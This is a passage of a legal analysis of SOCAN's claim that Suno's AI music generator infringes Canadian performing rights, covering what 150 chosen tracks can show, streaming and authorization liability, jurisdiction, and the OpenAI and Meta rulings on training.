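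### What 150 chosen tracks can show

Infringement depends on individual works, so one output that copies "Both Sides Now" can be enough for that song, however many original tracks Suno generates. SOCAN can therefore win without knowing how often Suno copies songs. But a strong case on Mitchell's song would not prove that Suno infringed "Photograph". The five tracks on SOCAN's website are presumably among its strongest examples, and the other 145 may include weaker matches. In its press release, SOCAN describes the outputs it has found as "identical or similar" to its songs, but similarity alone is not infringement.

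A Canadian judge may also have to consider how users obtained particular tracks. According to a student post from the Allard School of Law, courts will probably deal with copyrighted material in AI outputs case by case, depending partly on the prompt, and a blanket prohibition is unlikely.

SOCAN at least gives the court specific outputs and songs to compare. In August 2025, according to Law360's *Justice et al v. Suno, Inc* (2025), Suno asked a Massachusetts judge to trim a proposed class action by independent musicians, arguing that they had not supported their broader claim that Suno's outputs were infringing copies. That argument would be harder to make against a list of 150 tracks with recordings and sheet music for the leading examples.

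The list is much less useful for estimating how common copying is, both because SOCAN picked the strongest matches and because of how it may have searched for them. Anyone searching a public platform for copies would naturally start with song titles and artists' names. That search would find tracks like the "Avril Lavigne cover", whose creators probably wanted a version of the song, but would miss a track that had Lavigne's melody under a new title and new lyrics, perhaps made by a user who didn't know the tune existed. A list compiled this way could overstate the share of copies that users requested and understate the number that the model made without being asked.

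A random sample would give a better estimate. If one output in 100,000 were a copy, an investigator would need to draw about 300,000 at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one copy. SOCAN estimates that Suno generates that many in roughly an hour, but someone would then have to compare them with millions of songs. Software could screen them first, but if it flagged 5% of them, the rate Kim and colleagues set, experts would still have to listen to 15,000.

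## Which of Suno's acts would infringe the performing right?

A person infringes the performing right only by performing a song in public or communicating it to the public, so an exact copy of "Both Sides Now" that sits unheard on a private server does not infringe it. SOCAN's strongest allegation is therefore that Suno streams copied songs from a page anyone can search. The hardest allegation to prove is that Suno infringes by generating a copy that only one user hears. The allegations about remixes and uploads to other services depend largely on what happens to a track after Suno's model generates it.

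### The provisions

Under section 27(1) of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985), a person infringes copyright by doing, without the owner's consent, anything that only the owner has the right to do. Section 3(1) lists the owner's rights. Paragraph (f) covers communicating a musical work "to the public by telecommunication", which includes sending it over the internet. The owner also has the sole right "to authorize any such acts", so a company can infringe by communicating a song itself or by authorizing somebody else to do it. Section 27(1) does not require proof that the infringer knew about the copying, so Suno's knowledge matters mainly if SOCAN has to rely on authorization.

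Parliament added section 2.4(1.1) through the *Copyright Modernization Act* (2012). Under that section, communicating a work to the public includes making it available online so that people can access it from a place and at a time they choose. The Copyright Board concluded that a streaming service therefore owed one royalty for posting a song and another when somebody played it. SOCAN defended that reading up to the Supreme Court of Canada and lost in *SOCAN v. Entertainment Software Assn* (2022). The court held that a service performs a work as soon as it makes the work available for streaming, and that posting the song and later streaming it engage section 3(1)(f) only once.

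In the same decision, the court distinguished streams from downloads. A stream gives the listener temporary access to a song and engages the performing right. A download gives the listener a lasting copy and engages the reproduction right, and a service that offers downloads engages the right to authorize reproductions. One activity can engage only one of these rights. If Suno offers a track that copies "Sk8er Boi" for both streaming and download, SOCAN's performing right claim covers only the streaming.

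### Listing and streaming a track on the "Explore" page

The case that helps SOCAN most is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Rogers Communications v. SOCAN* (2012). In 1995, SOCAN proposed royalty rates for music on the internet, and several telecommunications companies that sold music online eventually challenged them. The companies argued that each stream was private because it went from one server to one customer, at that customer's request. The court rejected this argument. It pointed out that, on the companies' theory, one email to 100 strangers would be a communication to the public but 100 separate emails with the same content would not. It saw no reason for copyright to depend on such a technicality.

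The court looked instead at what the services did over time. They offered a catalogue to any customer willing to pay, not just to "a narrow group, such as a family or a circle of friends", and they hoped to transmit each song as often as possible. The court therefore held that every stream from such a catalogue is a communication to the public, "starting with the first".

Suno's "Explore" page fits this description well, because anyone who finds a track there can play it. If one of those tracks contains a substantial part of Mitchell's song, streaming it communicates her song to the public, even if only one person plays it. Because of the 2022 decision, SOCAN does not need to prove that anyone played the track. Otherwise, Suno could argue that only SOCAN's own investigators had streamed an obscure track.

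It also means SOCAN cannot count listing a song and streaming it as two infringements of the same right. The two allegations support each other, but they concern a single use of the song.

Suno's best reply is that the companies in *Rogers* chose what to sell, while its own catalogue fills up automatically and no employee decides to offer a copy of "Life is a Highway". The difference is real but probably not decisive, because the court's reasoning depended on who could receive the songs, and section 27(1) contains no exception for a company that did not know what it was streaming.

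Suno could also argue that its users do the communicating. Under section 2.4(1)(b) of the *Copyright Act*, a person does not communicate a work if their "only act" is to provide the means of telecommunication another person needs to communicate it. This protects internet service providers, for example. In *SOCAN v. CAIP* (2004), the Supreme Court explained that an intermediary keeps this protection as long as it acts as a conduit and stays neutral towards the content.

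Suno's model generates the sound, its servers store and stream it, and its search page helps strangers find it. Suno also claims to own what its free users generate. It would therefore have trouble persuading a judge that it merely carries other people's messages.

The user may still share responsibility. If a subscriber generates a copy of "Photograph", leaves it private for a week and then chooses to publish it, the subscriber has made the song available to the public, and Suno very likely has too. The argument that users were responsible would be even weaker if Suno's software published tracks unless users opted out, so it is worth establishing the default settings at the time of each of the 150 tracks.

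### Generating a track for one user

Now suppose the user keeps the copy of "Photograph" private. Suno has generated a song that SOCAN represents and streamed it to a customer. Suno or the user has probably reproduced the song if the track is close enough to the original, but only one person has heard the performance.

The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). The Law Society's Great Library in Toronto faxed court decisions and extracts from legal books to individual lawyers who asked for them. The court held that faxing a single copy to a single person was not a communication to the public. It added that repeatedly transmitting the same work to many recipients might be one, but that nobody had proved this had happened.

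In *Rogers*, the court explained that this did not help the online music services because they transmitted their songs to any customer. The library had not opened its collection to everyone, since its staff considered each request and could refuse it.

Suno's private tracks partly resemble the transmissions in both cases. An automated system serves anyone who signs up, as in *Rogers*, and no librarian considers the request. But the customer asks for something particular, as in *CCH*, and receives a transmission that Suno may never make to anybody else. Suno does not advertise "Photograph" to its users or expect to deliver it again.

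SOCAN has a good answer in the wording of the Act. Section 3(1)(f) refers to communicating the *work* to the public, and the work is Nickelback's song, not the audio file. Suppose 50 users in different cities paste in the song's lyrics, and each receives a different recording with the original melody. Suno has communicated the same song to 50 strangers. The court relied on this wording in *Rogers* when it declined to follow *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), an American case in which the judges considered the potential audience for each transmission. The American statute directed them to do that, while the Canadian one refers more broadly to the work.

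This argument works best for songs that Suno's model reproduces often. SOCAN would need records of private generations, which only Suno has, and an expert to compare the generated songs with the originals. If the records showed dozens of private copies of one song, a judge could reasonably treat them as a series of communications to the public. For a song the model reproduced only once, after an unusual prompt, *CCH* would be the closer precedent.

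SOCAN's press release also lists "making the Suno platform available to the public in Canada" as an infringing act. Mach describes a similar allegation, that Suno infringes by making members' music available to users to help them generate their own works. These allegations make most sense if a model that has memorised a song already makes it available, as a streaming catalogue does, because a user can obtain the song at any time by entering the right prompt.

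No Supreme Court of Canada decision settles that point. SOCAN could rely on the principle of technological neutrality, under which old and new ways of delivering the same thing should engage the same rights. The Court has traced how the right expanded with technology. The 1931 version covered radio, but it did not cover cable companies until Parliament extended the right to all telecommunication in 1988. To a listener, a song that a model reliably produces when given its lyrics is not very different from one that a database returns when given its title.

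A database returns the song every time, but a model may not. An expert could test this by entering the lyrics of "Both Sides Now" 100 times. If Mitchell's melody came back in 90 of the tracks, it would be fair to say that the public could reach her song when it chose, but that would be hard to say if it came back in only one. The great majority of users never ask for an existing song and are not receiving anybody's repertoire, so opening the platform to the public cannot by itself infringe the performing right in all the songs used to train the model.

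Intermediate cases include a user sending a private track to a sister, a band or 500 people on a mailing list. A sister is within the "circle of friends" and family that the court had in mind, but a mailing list of strangers probably is not. A fairly small audience can also be public under section 2.4(1)(a) of the Act, which counts people in separate apartments or hotel rooms in the same building as part of the public, even if the communication is meant only for them.

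SOCAN says all 150 tracks on its list were publicly available, so it can win on those tracks without a ruling on private listening. Such a ruling would matter more for Suno's future conduct. If only public streaming infringed the performing right, Suno could comply by keeping copied songs off its public pages while still generating them for individual customers. SOCAN would then have to use another right to stop the private copies.

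### Allowing remixes

A user who wants to turn "Sk8er Boi" into a K-pop song may start by uploading a recording, which makes a copy. Suno's model then generates a new version, which also copies the song if the melody survives. Neither step communicates the song to the public. If the user publishes the result, it is in the same legal position as any other track on the "Explore" page.

The remix feature is therefore hard to treat as a separate infringement of the performing right. It is mainly useful to SOCAN as evidence about Suno's responsibility for its users. Unlike a blank prompt box, which doesn't suggest copying anything, the feature needs an existing song to work on. But that song may be the user's own or one they have permission to change, and plenty of musicians would find such a tool useful. SOCAN would have to show how people use it and how much of what they upload belongs to somebody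 else.

One track was titled "Sk8er Boi (K-pop remix) (Avril Lavigne cover)", so anyone at Suno who had looked at its page could have seen what it was. Searching published titles for the word "cover" would also have found it, without any analysis of the audio. Whether a user could invoke one of the Act's exceptions for a particular remix is a separate question about defences.

### Sending a track to Spotify, Apple Music or YouTube

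SOCAN's complaint about uploads to other services fits the performing right less comfortably than its complaint about streaming on Suno's own platform.

If a subscriber generates a copy of "Life is a Highway", downloads it and releases it on Spotify, the download engages the reproduction right under the Supreme Court of Canada's 2022 decision. So does the copy that the subscriber sends to Spotify or a distributor. No one communicates Cochrane's song to the public until Spotify offers the track for streaming, and that communication comes from Spotify's servers, not Suno's. SOCAN would have to show that Suno authorized it.

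Spotify's own licence may also affect whether Suno infringes. Streaming services pay collective societies for the right to perform the songs in their catalogues, and such a licence ordinarily includes cover versions. If Spotify's licence from SOCAN covers every performance of "Life is a Highway" in Canada, a stream of the Suno track may be a licensed performance of Cochrane's song. Suno would probably not infringe by authorizing a stream that SOCAN had already licensed. SOCAN might reply that its licence does not cover unauthorized copies, which would depend on the terms.

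Songwriters could still lose money. If the subscriber registered the track as an original composition, Spotify's records would not connect it with Cochrane, and his share of the royalties could go to someone else or to nobody. A court might see that as a serious harm, but it comes from false information about who wrote the song and isn't obviously an infringement of the performing right by Suno.

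The exports may matter more as evidence of scale and of benefit to Suno. The chance to earn money on Spotify is one reason to pay for a subscription. A judge deciding whether Suno encouraged copying could consider that, along with the possibility that most of the tracks subscribers release are original.

### Is Suno responsible for what its users do?

SOCAN can argue that Suno infringes directly when it streams songs from its own servers, which would make the user's part in creating them largely irrelevant. Whether Suno authorized the infringement becomes important when someone else communicates the song, as Spotify does, or if a judge accepts that the user, rather than Suno, communicated it from the "Explore" page.

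The leading case is again *CCH*. Besides its fax service, the Great Library had photocopiers that visitors could use without supervision. Legal publishers said the Law Society had authorized any infringing copies that the visitors made. The Supreme Court disagreed. It said that to authorize an infringement is to "sanction, approve and countenance" it. A court can infer approval without an explicit instruction, including from a sufficient degree of indifference. But a person doesn't authorize infringement merely by letting others use equipment that could be used to infringe. A court should presume that someone who permits an activity permits it only so far as the law allows. A plaintiff can overcome that presumption by showing that the defendant had a certain relationship with the people who infringed, or a certain degree of control over them.

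SOCAN's lawyers evidently had this test in mind. In the claim, as Mach quotes it, SOCAN alleges that Suno "encourages, or at least exhibits indifference to, the infringing behaviour of its users". SOCAN also accuses Suno of hiding behind its terms of use instead of taking steps to operate lawfully.

Suno can argue that it is in the same position as the library, so the presumption of lawful use would apply. Its users choose the prompts and lyrics, and they accept terms that make them responsible for what they enter. Suno has millions of customers who have no need to copy anything, and it cannot read each prompt before the model responds.

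Comparing Suno to a photocopier is less apt when the user supplies only lyrics. A photocopier contains no books, so its user must bring the page to be copied. But if a user gives Suno only the lyrics of "Both Sides Now" and the track has Joni Mitchell's melody, the melody came from Suno's model. The comparison is fairer when a user uploads "Sk8er Boi" and asks for a new arrangement, because that user supplied the song.

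Suno also differs from the Law Society in how much control it has. The Law Society did not choose which works its library's visitors copied and had no particular power over the visitors. Suno runs every generation on its own computers and can close a user's account. Its guardrails are sensible precautions, but they also show that it can intervene between a user's request and the finished track, which a library with a photocopier could not have done.

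Indifference alone may not be enough for SOCAN to prove authorization. In *Voltage Holdings v. Doe #1* (2023), a film company sued internet subscribers after someone used their connections to share a film. The Federal Court of Appeal held that a subscriber who kept sharing a connection after receiving notices of infringement had not necessarily authorized the infringement. Suno has far more control over its service than a subscriber has over other people using the connection, but the decision suggests that SOCAN should focus on what Suno could have prevented, not only on what it failed to do.

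According to Music Business Worldwide, SOCAN says that Suno's introduction of guardrails "years after its launch" confirms that Suno knew its business was infringing and could have acted much earlier. The publishers in *CCH* made a similar argument about a copyright notice that the library had posted above its photocopiers. The Federal Court of Appeal treated the notice as an acknowledgement that people would use the machines illegally, but the Supreme Court said that this was an error. Suno can argue by analogy that adding guardrails against copying does not amount to admitting that its service is meant for copying.

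That answers the word "confirms" well, but not the whole argument. The lyric filter shows at least that Suno recognised a risk by the time it built the filter, and that the remedy was technically possible. If SOCAN proves that Suno knew earlier that lyrics produced copied melodies, the delay could support a finding of indifference. The American labels' lawsuit, which included an example from "Johnny B. Goode", gave Suno reason to look into this in 2024. Internal messages and test results from that period would be much better evidence than the date of the filter.

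Suno also knew more once SOCAN filed its claim on 2 September 2026. Before then, the company could say it did not know that a particular track among hundreds of millions copied "Femme Like U", but it has since had a list of 150 tracks. In *SOCAN v. CAIP*, the Supreme Court accepted that a host that learns of infringing material and fails to take it down may, in some circumstances, authorize the infringement. Whether Suno removed the tracks after the claim, and how quickly, is therefore relevant.

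SOCAN might also rely on section 27(2.3) of the Act, which applies to anyone who provides an online service "primarily for the purpose of enabling acts of copyright infringement" if an actual infringement results. Parliament wrote it to target pirate websites. A court may consider, among other things, how the company promoted the service, whether it knew of a significant number of infringements, what other significant uses the service has, what the company did to limit infringement, and whether the service would be viable without infringement.

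Some of these factors could count against Suno, especially its ability to limit copying, but the word "primarily" is a serious obstacle for SOCAN. People use Suno to make birthday songs, demos and background music, and a list of 150 tracks cannot show that a service producing millions a day exists mainly to infringe. SOCAN would need evidence that copying accounts for a large share of what users do or pay for. Ordinary infringement under section 27(1) suits SOCAN's claim much better because it requires no finding about the purpose of the whole service.

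### Why sue over outputs and not over training?

A claim about training would rest on the reproduction right, so Suno could lose on training even if every track its model generated were original. Lawful training would not protect Suno from a separate claim over the model's outputs.

The law on outputs is more settled. SOCAN was a party to both *Rogers* and the 2022 decision, and it can apply them to a new kind of streaming catalogue. Canadian courts have yet to give a comparable answer on training. A key issue in Canadian news companies' lawsuit against OpenAI is whether training a model on their articles counts as reproduction at all, according to a 2025 legal commentary summarised in the University of Alberta's *Issues and Selected Commentary Regarding Generative AI*. Hathout notes that three Canadian writers have also proposed a class action against Google in the Federal Court over training.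 Either case could produce a ruling before SOCAN's does.

Suing over outputs also avoids two problems with suing over training. Suno may have done all its training outside Canada, and could then argue that Canadian copyright law does not apply to the copying. A stream to a listener in Winnipeg has a much clearer connection with Canada. SOCAN could also get its evidence from a public website, so it did not have to wait for Suno to disclose its training data.

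A claim based on outputs would cover only songs that Suno's models have copied closely enough for a court to recognise. A songwriter whose work helped train the model but never reappeared in a track would get nothing. Suno could also reduce its legal exposure by improving its filters, without paying for the music it had already used. A successful claim about training would cover far more songs and would be harder to avoid through technical changes.

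Music Business Worldwide describes GEMA's case against Suno as being about training, but Hathout reports that the Munich court also found against Suno for allowing the songs to be reproduced.

SOCAN has not said why it left training out of the infringements it alleges, and it says on its litigation page that it will not comment on activities its claim does not address. The legal advantages of a claim about outputs are one plausible reason. Another is that SOCAN owns performing rights and can therefore sue over them in its own name, while an organisation that only licenses reproduction rights on a publisher's behalf may need the publisher to join the lawsuit.

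SOCAN may also have been waiting to control more reproduction rights before suing over them, but the timing of the CMRRA purchase is weak evidence for this third explanation. SOCAN announced on 29 July 2026 that it would buy the agency from SoundExchange, an American organisation that collects royalties for digital music, and the sale closed the day before SOCAN sued. But SOCAN was collecting reproduction royalties before the purchase, and it described the deal as a way to streamline services for publishers and creators. Its lawyers must also have been working on such a detailed claim for some time before the sale closed.

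If SOCAN wants to add the reproduction right, the Federal Court's rules let it amend its claim freely until Suno files a defence, and afterwards with Suno's consent or the court's permission. An amendment could cover the private copies and the downloads as well as training, since all involve making copies. SOCAN would first have to show that it owns the reproduction rights in the songs, or bring in the publishers that do.

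## Can a Canadian court apply Canadian law to a service run from the United States?

A Canadian court can probably apply Canadian copyright law when Suno streams a copied song from an American server to a listener in Toronto, because the Supreme Court of Canada has held that an internet transmission happens partly where someone receives it. It is much harder to apply Canadian law to copying done abroad to train a model. In November 2026, the Federal Court threw out a lawsuit against Meta over that kind of copying.

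Suno could raise three separate objections:

- **Subject-matter jurisdiction** is a court's power to hear a particular type of dispute.
- **Personal jurisdiction** is a court's authority over a particular defendant.
- **Territorial scope** concerns the statute, not the court. The Copyright Act applies to Canada, so an act done entirely elsewhere doesn't infringe it, even if a Canadian court has authority over the company responsible.

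### The Federal Court's power to hear the claim

Provincial superior courts can hear almost any civil dispute, but the Federal Court has only the powers that Parliament gives it. The Federal Court (2023) explained the test for its jurisdiction in *SOCAN v. Vidéotron*. A federal statute must give the court jurisdiction, federal law must be essential to deciding the case, and that law must be a "law of Canada" in the constitutional sense.

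In that case, the media company Québecor had deducted about $1.4 million from royalties it owed SOCAN, saying it had overpaid in earlier years. Québecor argued that the dispute was about interpreting a contract, which is a matter of provincial law. The judge considered the essential nature of SOCAN's claim rather than just its wording, and refused to strike it. SOCAN was asking for royalties under approved rates or, failing that, damages for infringement, and both remedies come from the Copyright Act.

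SOCAN's claim against Suno is simpler because they have no contract to interpret, and section 41.24 of the Act lets both the Federal Court and the provincial courts hear civil copyright claims. Suno has little to gain from contesting the Federal Court's power to hear the claim.

### The 2004 internet providers case

The leading case on territorial scope came out of SOCAN's first attempt to collect royalties for online music. SOCAN wanted internet service providers to pay, and their trade association, the Canadian Association of Internet Providers (CAIP), objected. The Copyright Board decided that a communication occurs in Canada only if it comes from a server in Canada. Under that rule, SOCAN could not have collected royalties for a song sent from a server in Buffalo to a listener in Toronto.

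The Supreme Court rejected the Board's rule in *SOCAN v. CAIP* (2004). Justice Binnie, writing for the majority, reasoned that at the end of a transmission the listener has a musical work they did not have before, wherever it came from. The Copyright Act therefore applies to an international transmission that has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. The relevant factors include where the content provider, the host server, the intermediaries that carry the data and the end user are located, and their weight depends on the circumstances.

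The court drew on earlier cases about telephones. In *Libman v. The Queen* (1985), salespeople in Toronto had phoned Americans to sell them worthless shares, and the Supreme Court let Canada prosecute even though the victims were abroad. In *Canadian Liberty Net* (1998), a group under a Canadian court order to stop its recorded hate messages moved them to a number in Washington State and told Canadian callers where to find them. The Supreme Court upheld the contempt finding. Canadian law could therefore apply to a communication sent from Canada or received there.

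Suno will probably rely on the majority's caution in the same judgment that a foreign content provider is not automatically liable whenever its music reaches a Canadian listener. The majority did not have to decide when such a provider would be liable, because SOCAN was seeking money from Canadian internet providers. It mentioned the Board's suggestion that a foreign company might be liable for a transmission aimed at Canada.

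### A stream from an American server to Toronto

Suppose a listener in Toronto plays the Suno version of "Both Sides Now" from the "Explore" page. The content provider is Suno, in Massachusetts, or arguably the user who made the track, who could be anywhere. The host server is probably in the United States. The intermediaries are in both countries, because American networks pass the data to a Canadian internet provider. The end user is in Canada.

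Most of the activity before the listener presses play happens in the United States, but a judge would consider the nature of the dispute as well as the number of factors on each side. SOCAN is asserting a Canadian right to be paid when music reaches the public, and reception in Canada is central to that right.

Suno would also have trouble describing its Canadian audience as accidental if it knowingly sells subscriptions to Canadians. Canada has about 0.5% of the world's population, and the same share of Suno's two million paying subscribers would be 10,000 people. The actual number is probably higher, because Canada is wealthy and mostly English-speaking. Suno's billing records would contain the exact figure.

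Suno's technical records could strengthen the connection to Canada. Streaming companies often store temporary copies of files on servers near their listeners so playback starts faster. If Suno does this in Toronto or Montreal, some of its streams to Canadians may never cross the border.

SOCAN says Suno made all 150 listed outputs available and streamed them in Canada. Plays by ordinary Canadian listeners would help show a real connection with Canada. If SOCAN's own investigators were the only people in Canada who played a track, Suno could argue that SOCAN created the connection itself.

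### *Toronto Star v. OpenAI*

Ontario courts have twice refused to send a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, an American company, to the United States. The plaintiffs are some of Canada's largest news organizations, including the *Toronto Star*, *The Globe and Mail*, Postmedia, The Canadian Press and CBC/Radio-Canada. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles from the internet to build and run the models behind ChatGPT. They are suing for copyright infringement, breach of their websites' terms of use and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at their expense).

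OpenAI asked the Ontario Superior Court to dismiss the news publishers' copyright lawsuit or leave it to an American court. It said that it was not located in Ontario, did no business there, and had trained its models and crawled the web elsewhere (Medicine Hat News, *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*, 2025). It also argued that the court had no subject-matter jurisdiction over acts outside Canada (JD Supra, *No Office, No Problem*).

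Justice Kimmel rejected the subject-matter argument in November 2025. A provincial superior court can hear all kinds of civil claims unless a statute or an agreement removes that power, so the reach of the Copyright Act did not affect the court's power to hear the case.

For personal jurisdiction, the judge used the Supreme Court's test from *Club Resorts v. Van Breda* (2012). Under that test, a court can presume that it has authority over a foreign defendant if the defendant lives or carries on business in the province, if it committed the alleged wrong there, or if a contract connected with the dispute was made there. The defendant can then argue that the connection is too weak to tie the dispute to the province.

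Justice Kimmel found three such connections:

- Some of the OpenAI companies carried on business in Ontario. They gathered data from Canadian websites, and they advertised and sold services to people in the province.
- The publishers had a "good arguable case" that OpenAI had infringed copyright in Ontario, for example by scraping websites hosted there. This is a low standard, based on what the publishers alleged and not on proof at a trial.
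- The websites' terms of use were arguably contracts made in Ontario, which OpenAI had accepted by using the sites.

The judge dismissed the claims against four OpenAI companies and let those against six others proceed. The six include OpenAI Inc. and OpenAI OpCo LLC, according to the publishers' lawyers in *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)*. The judge also rejected the argument that an American court would be more suitable for the case.

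The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). Justice B.W. Miller wrote the court's reasons. The publishers can now pursue their case in Ontario, but they still have to prove it. Justice Kimmel had not decided whether OpenAI infringed copyright or whether the Copyright Act covers its training. OpenAI remained free to argue later that the Act does not apply to what it did abroad.

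*Van Breda* requires a specific connection before a Canadian court can assert jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court did not list an effect on Canadians as one. JD Supra's conclusion that Canadian courts may assert jurisdiction when a company's services affect Canadian intellectual property or Canadian users is therefore too broad.

Justice Kimmel's ruling also had weak points. In *Van Breda*, the Supreme Court said that carrying on business in a place generally requires an actual, not only virtual, presence there, such as an office or regular visits. But Justice Kimmel relied entirely on online activity, following British Columbia rulings about Google. The judge also applied the test from *SOCAN v. CAIP* to the copying of articles, although the Supreme Court had developed that test for communications.

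### Does the Federal Court have authority over Suno?

The Federal Court covers the whole country, so it would look for connections between Suno and Canada as a whole, not only Ontario. SOCAN's proposal to hold the trial in Toronto does not place the case under Ontario's courts.

SOCAN can point to Suno's Canadian subscribers if online sales are enough to count as carrying on business, but if an actual presence is necessary, it would need to show that Suno has an office, staff or something similar in Canada. The contract connection is weaker than it was for the publishers, because SOCAN has no contract with Suno and the terms Suno's subscribers accept are only loosely connected with a songwriter's claim.

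The strongest connection between SOCAN's claim and Canada is the alleged infringement. In *Toronto Star*, the publishers had to extend a test for communications to cover the copying of articles. SOCAN can apply the test to the kind of act the Supreme Court meant it to cover, a transmission that ends with a listener in Canada. One connection is enough unless Suno can show that it is too weak.

Suno could cite *Desjean v. Intermix Media* (2006) in its favour. A Quebec man accused a California-based company of hiding advertising software in free programs that people downloaded. The Federal Court held that it had no jurisdiction because the company had too little connection with Canada, and the Federal Court of Appeal agreed. The case shows that a Canadian's ability to download something from a foreign website does not always establish jurisdiction. But it predates *Van Breda* and concerned misleading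 advertising, not a right to control communications to the public.

Even if the Federal Court had authority over Suno, the company could ask it to step aside for an American court. Suno would have to show that the other court was clearly more appropriate. Its engineers and servers are probably in the United States, and it is already defending copyright lawsuits in Massachusetts. But an American judge would have to apply Canadian law to performing rights in Canada, and Canadian courts have decades of precedent on those rights from cases involving SOCAN.

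To contest jurisdiction, Suno would need to object early, because a foreign company that files a full defence without objecting ordinarily accepts the court's authority. Even if it accepted that authority, Suno could still argue at trial that the Copyright Act does not cover what it did.

### *Clare v. Meta*

On 24 November 2026, eleven days after OpenAI lost its appeal, the Federal Court ruled for another American AI company, Meta, in a proposed class action. A group of writers that included Kerry Clare, Stephen Burrows and Arianne Des Rochers had accused Meta of infringing copyright by using books to train Llama, its family of language models.

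Justice Gagné struck the authors' statement of claim against Meta (Sookman) because Meta had done the copying and training in the United States (Entangled Text, *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit*, 2026).

This fits earlier decisions on the reproduction right. In *Sirius Canada v. CMRRA/SODRAC* (2010), a dispute over royalties for satellite radio, the Federal Court of Appeal held that infringement of that right depends on where the copy is made. A copy made on an American server does not infringe Canadian copyright, even if the copied work came from Canada. The Federal Court followed the same approach in *Maier Estate v. Bulger* (2024), a case about the photographer Vivian Maier's work.

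The courts have a good reason to treat the two rights differently. A copy of a song on a hard drive in Virginia is located there, even if its owner is in Toronto. But a stream's sender and receiver may be in different countries, so a court has to consider both locations.

The rulings on OpenAI and Meta can largely be reconciled because they addressed different questions. Justice Kimmel considered whether the Ontario court could hear the publishers' case against OpenAI and left the reach of the Copyright Act for later. Meta won because of where the copying and training took place. The facts also differed, as the publishers said that OpenAI had taken articles from websites hosted in Canada and had broken contracts made there. If OpenAI persuades the Ontario court that all the relevant copying occurred on American servers, the publishers' claim over training could fail for the same reason the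 authors' claim against Meta did.

The law on training is still developing. *Canadian author files class action against Meta* (Singh, 2025) reports that the writer James Bernard MacKinnon filed a similar proposed class action in British Columbia in April 2025, on behalf of Canadian residents whose works Meta allegedly used. Entangled Text reports that that case and another in Quebec are continuing, and that Meta made the same territorial argument at a hearing in October.

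Striking a claim does not always end a dispute either. Belmore Law's *MAMMA MIA, LET THE CLAIM GO* reports that in January 2026 the Federal Court struck part of a claim over Queen music videos on YouTube but let the plaintiff amend it.

Neither AI ruling binds the Federal Court in SOCAN's case. The court does not have to follow the Ontario courts, and its judges can depart from one another's decisions for good reason, though they usually follow them. They do have to follow the Federal Court of Appeal, so *Sirius* may be a bigger obstacle than *Clare* if SOCAN tries to add a claim over training. SOCAN would need evidence that Suno made some of the copies in Canada, for instance on a rented server in Montreal.

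SOCAN could have a Canadian reproduction claim over downloads even if it had none over training. If a track copies "Sk8er Boi" and a user in Toronto saves it to a laptop, the new copy is in Canada, wherever Suno trained its model. SOCAN would still have to show that it held the reproduction right and that Suno was responsible for the user's copy.

### Is a stream a firm enough connection?

Streaming outputs to Canadians would connect SOCAN's claim to Canada much more firmly than training would. The Supreme Court has held that the Copyright Act can apply to a communication because it is received in Canada, but the Federal Court of Appeal has rejected the equivalent argument for copies made abroad. Suno still has a serious argument that streaming to Canadians is not enough for the Act to apply.

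The argument starts from the Supreme Court of Canada's 2022 decision that posting a song for streaming already counts as performing it. Suno could say that it therefore completes the relevant act in the United States when it posts a track on a server there, and that a Canadian who presses play a month later only receives the result.

Suno could add that its website is the same for everyone and does nothing special to attract Canadians. If a listener's location were enough, a small company with one server would have to follow the copyright law of every country where somebody could open its website. Justice LeBel raised a related concern in a separate opinion in *SOCAN v. CAIP*, preferring to locate a communication at its host server. That rule would be more predictable and would give copyright owners less reason to monitor what people do online.

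These points have some force, but more for a free website with a handful of Canadian visitors than for a company with millions of subscribers that can see where its customers are. The majority in *SOCAN v. CAIP* accepted that one transmission might create obligations in two countries, and said that governments should resolve this through international agreements.

The 2022 decision doesn't clearly help Suno either. The court was deciding how many royalties a service owed, not where a performance takes place. It treated posting a song and streaming it as parts of one activity, which may continue as long as the song stays online. The wording of section 2.4(1.1) also favours SOCAN because it refers to access from a place the public chooses, and a listener in Toronto has chosen a place in Canada.

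If the court accepted Suno's argument, a foreign company could stream the whole Canadian repertoire to Canadians without a licence, as long as it kept its servers abroad. The Supreme Court probably did not intend this when it rejected the Board's server rule. SOCAN therefore has the better argument, although no Supreme Court decision has settled when a foreign service like Suno is liable.

### "In Canada and around the world"

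SOCAN alleges that Suno streams copied songs to users "in Canada and around the world". A Canadian court can most clearly apply Canadian law to the streams to users in Canada. Those include streams of foreign songs, such as "S.O.S. d'un terrien en détresse", if SOCAN holds the Canadian performing right.

Canada's Copyright Act almost certainly does not cover a stream from the United States to a listener in Munich, even if the songwriter is Canadian. German law would apply, and SOCAN would have trouble enforcing it in the Federal Court, because claims there must be based on Canadian federal law. The songwriter would normally depend on GEMA, the German collecting society, for compensation.

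Some streams to listeners abroad have a partial connection with Canada. Suppose a subscriber in Winnipeg generates a copy of "Photograph" and publishes it, and Suno streams it from Virginia to someone in Boston. SOCAN could argue that the communication began with a content provider in Canada. But SOCAN also wants to show that Suno, not the subscriber, communicates the song, so that Suno is directly liable, and that argument makes the subscriber's location less helpful. A stream sent to Boston from a Suno server in Canada would have a stronger connection, because Canada would be the country of transmission.

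Exports to Spotify are also harder to connect to Canada, because SOCAN would have to rely on authorization, and any authorization by Suno probably took place in Massachusetts. A court could still decide that authorizing a performance for Canadian listeners is connected closely enough to Canada for the Act to apply, but this is less certain than for Suno's own streams.

Foreign streams could still be useful as evidence. If Suno's model often produced Mitchell's melody for users in Germany, that would help show that it had memorised the song. But SOCAN could not claim Canadian damages for those streams merely because they helped prove its case.

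Canadian courts can sometimes order a company to act worldwide to address a Canadian wrong. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove another company's websites from its search results everywhere, because removing them only in Canada would not have stopped the harm. A federal judge in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. SOCAN would have trouble justifying an equally broad order if Suno could prevent the Canadian infringement by blocking the copied tracks for listeners in Canada.

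## What defences are open to Suno?

Suno's only public response to SOCAN's allegations has been to tell Mach in September that it was reviewing the statement of claim. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a statement of defence or a motion, though Suno could have filed one without press coverage.

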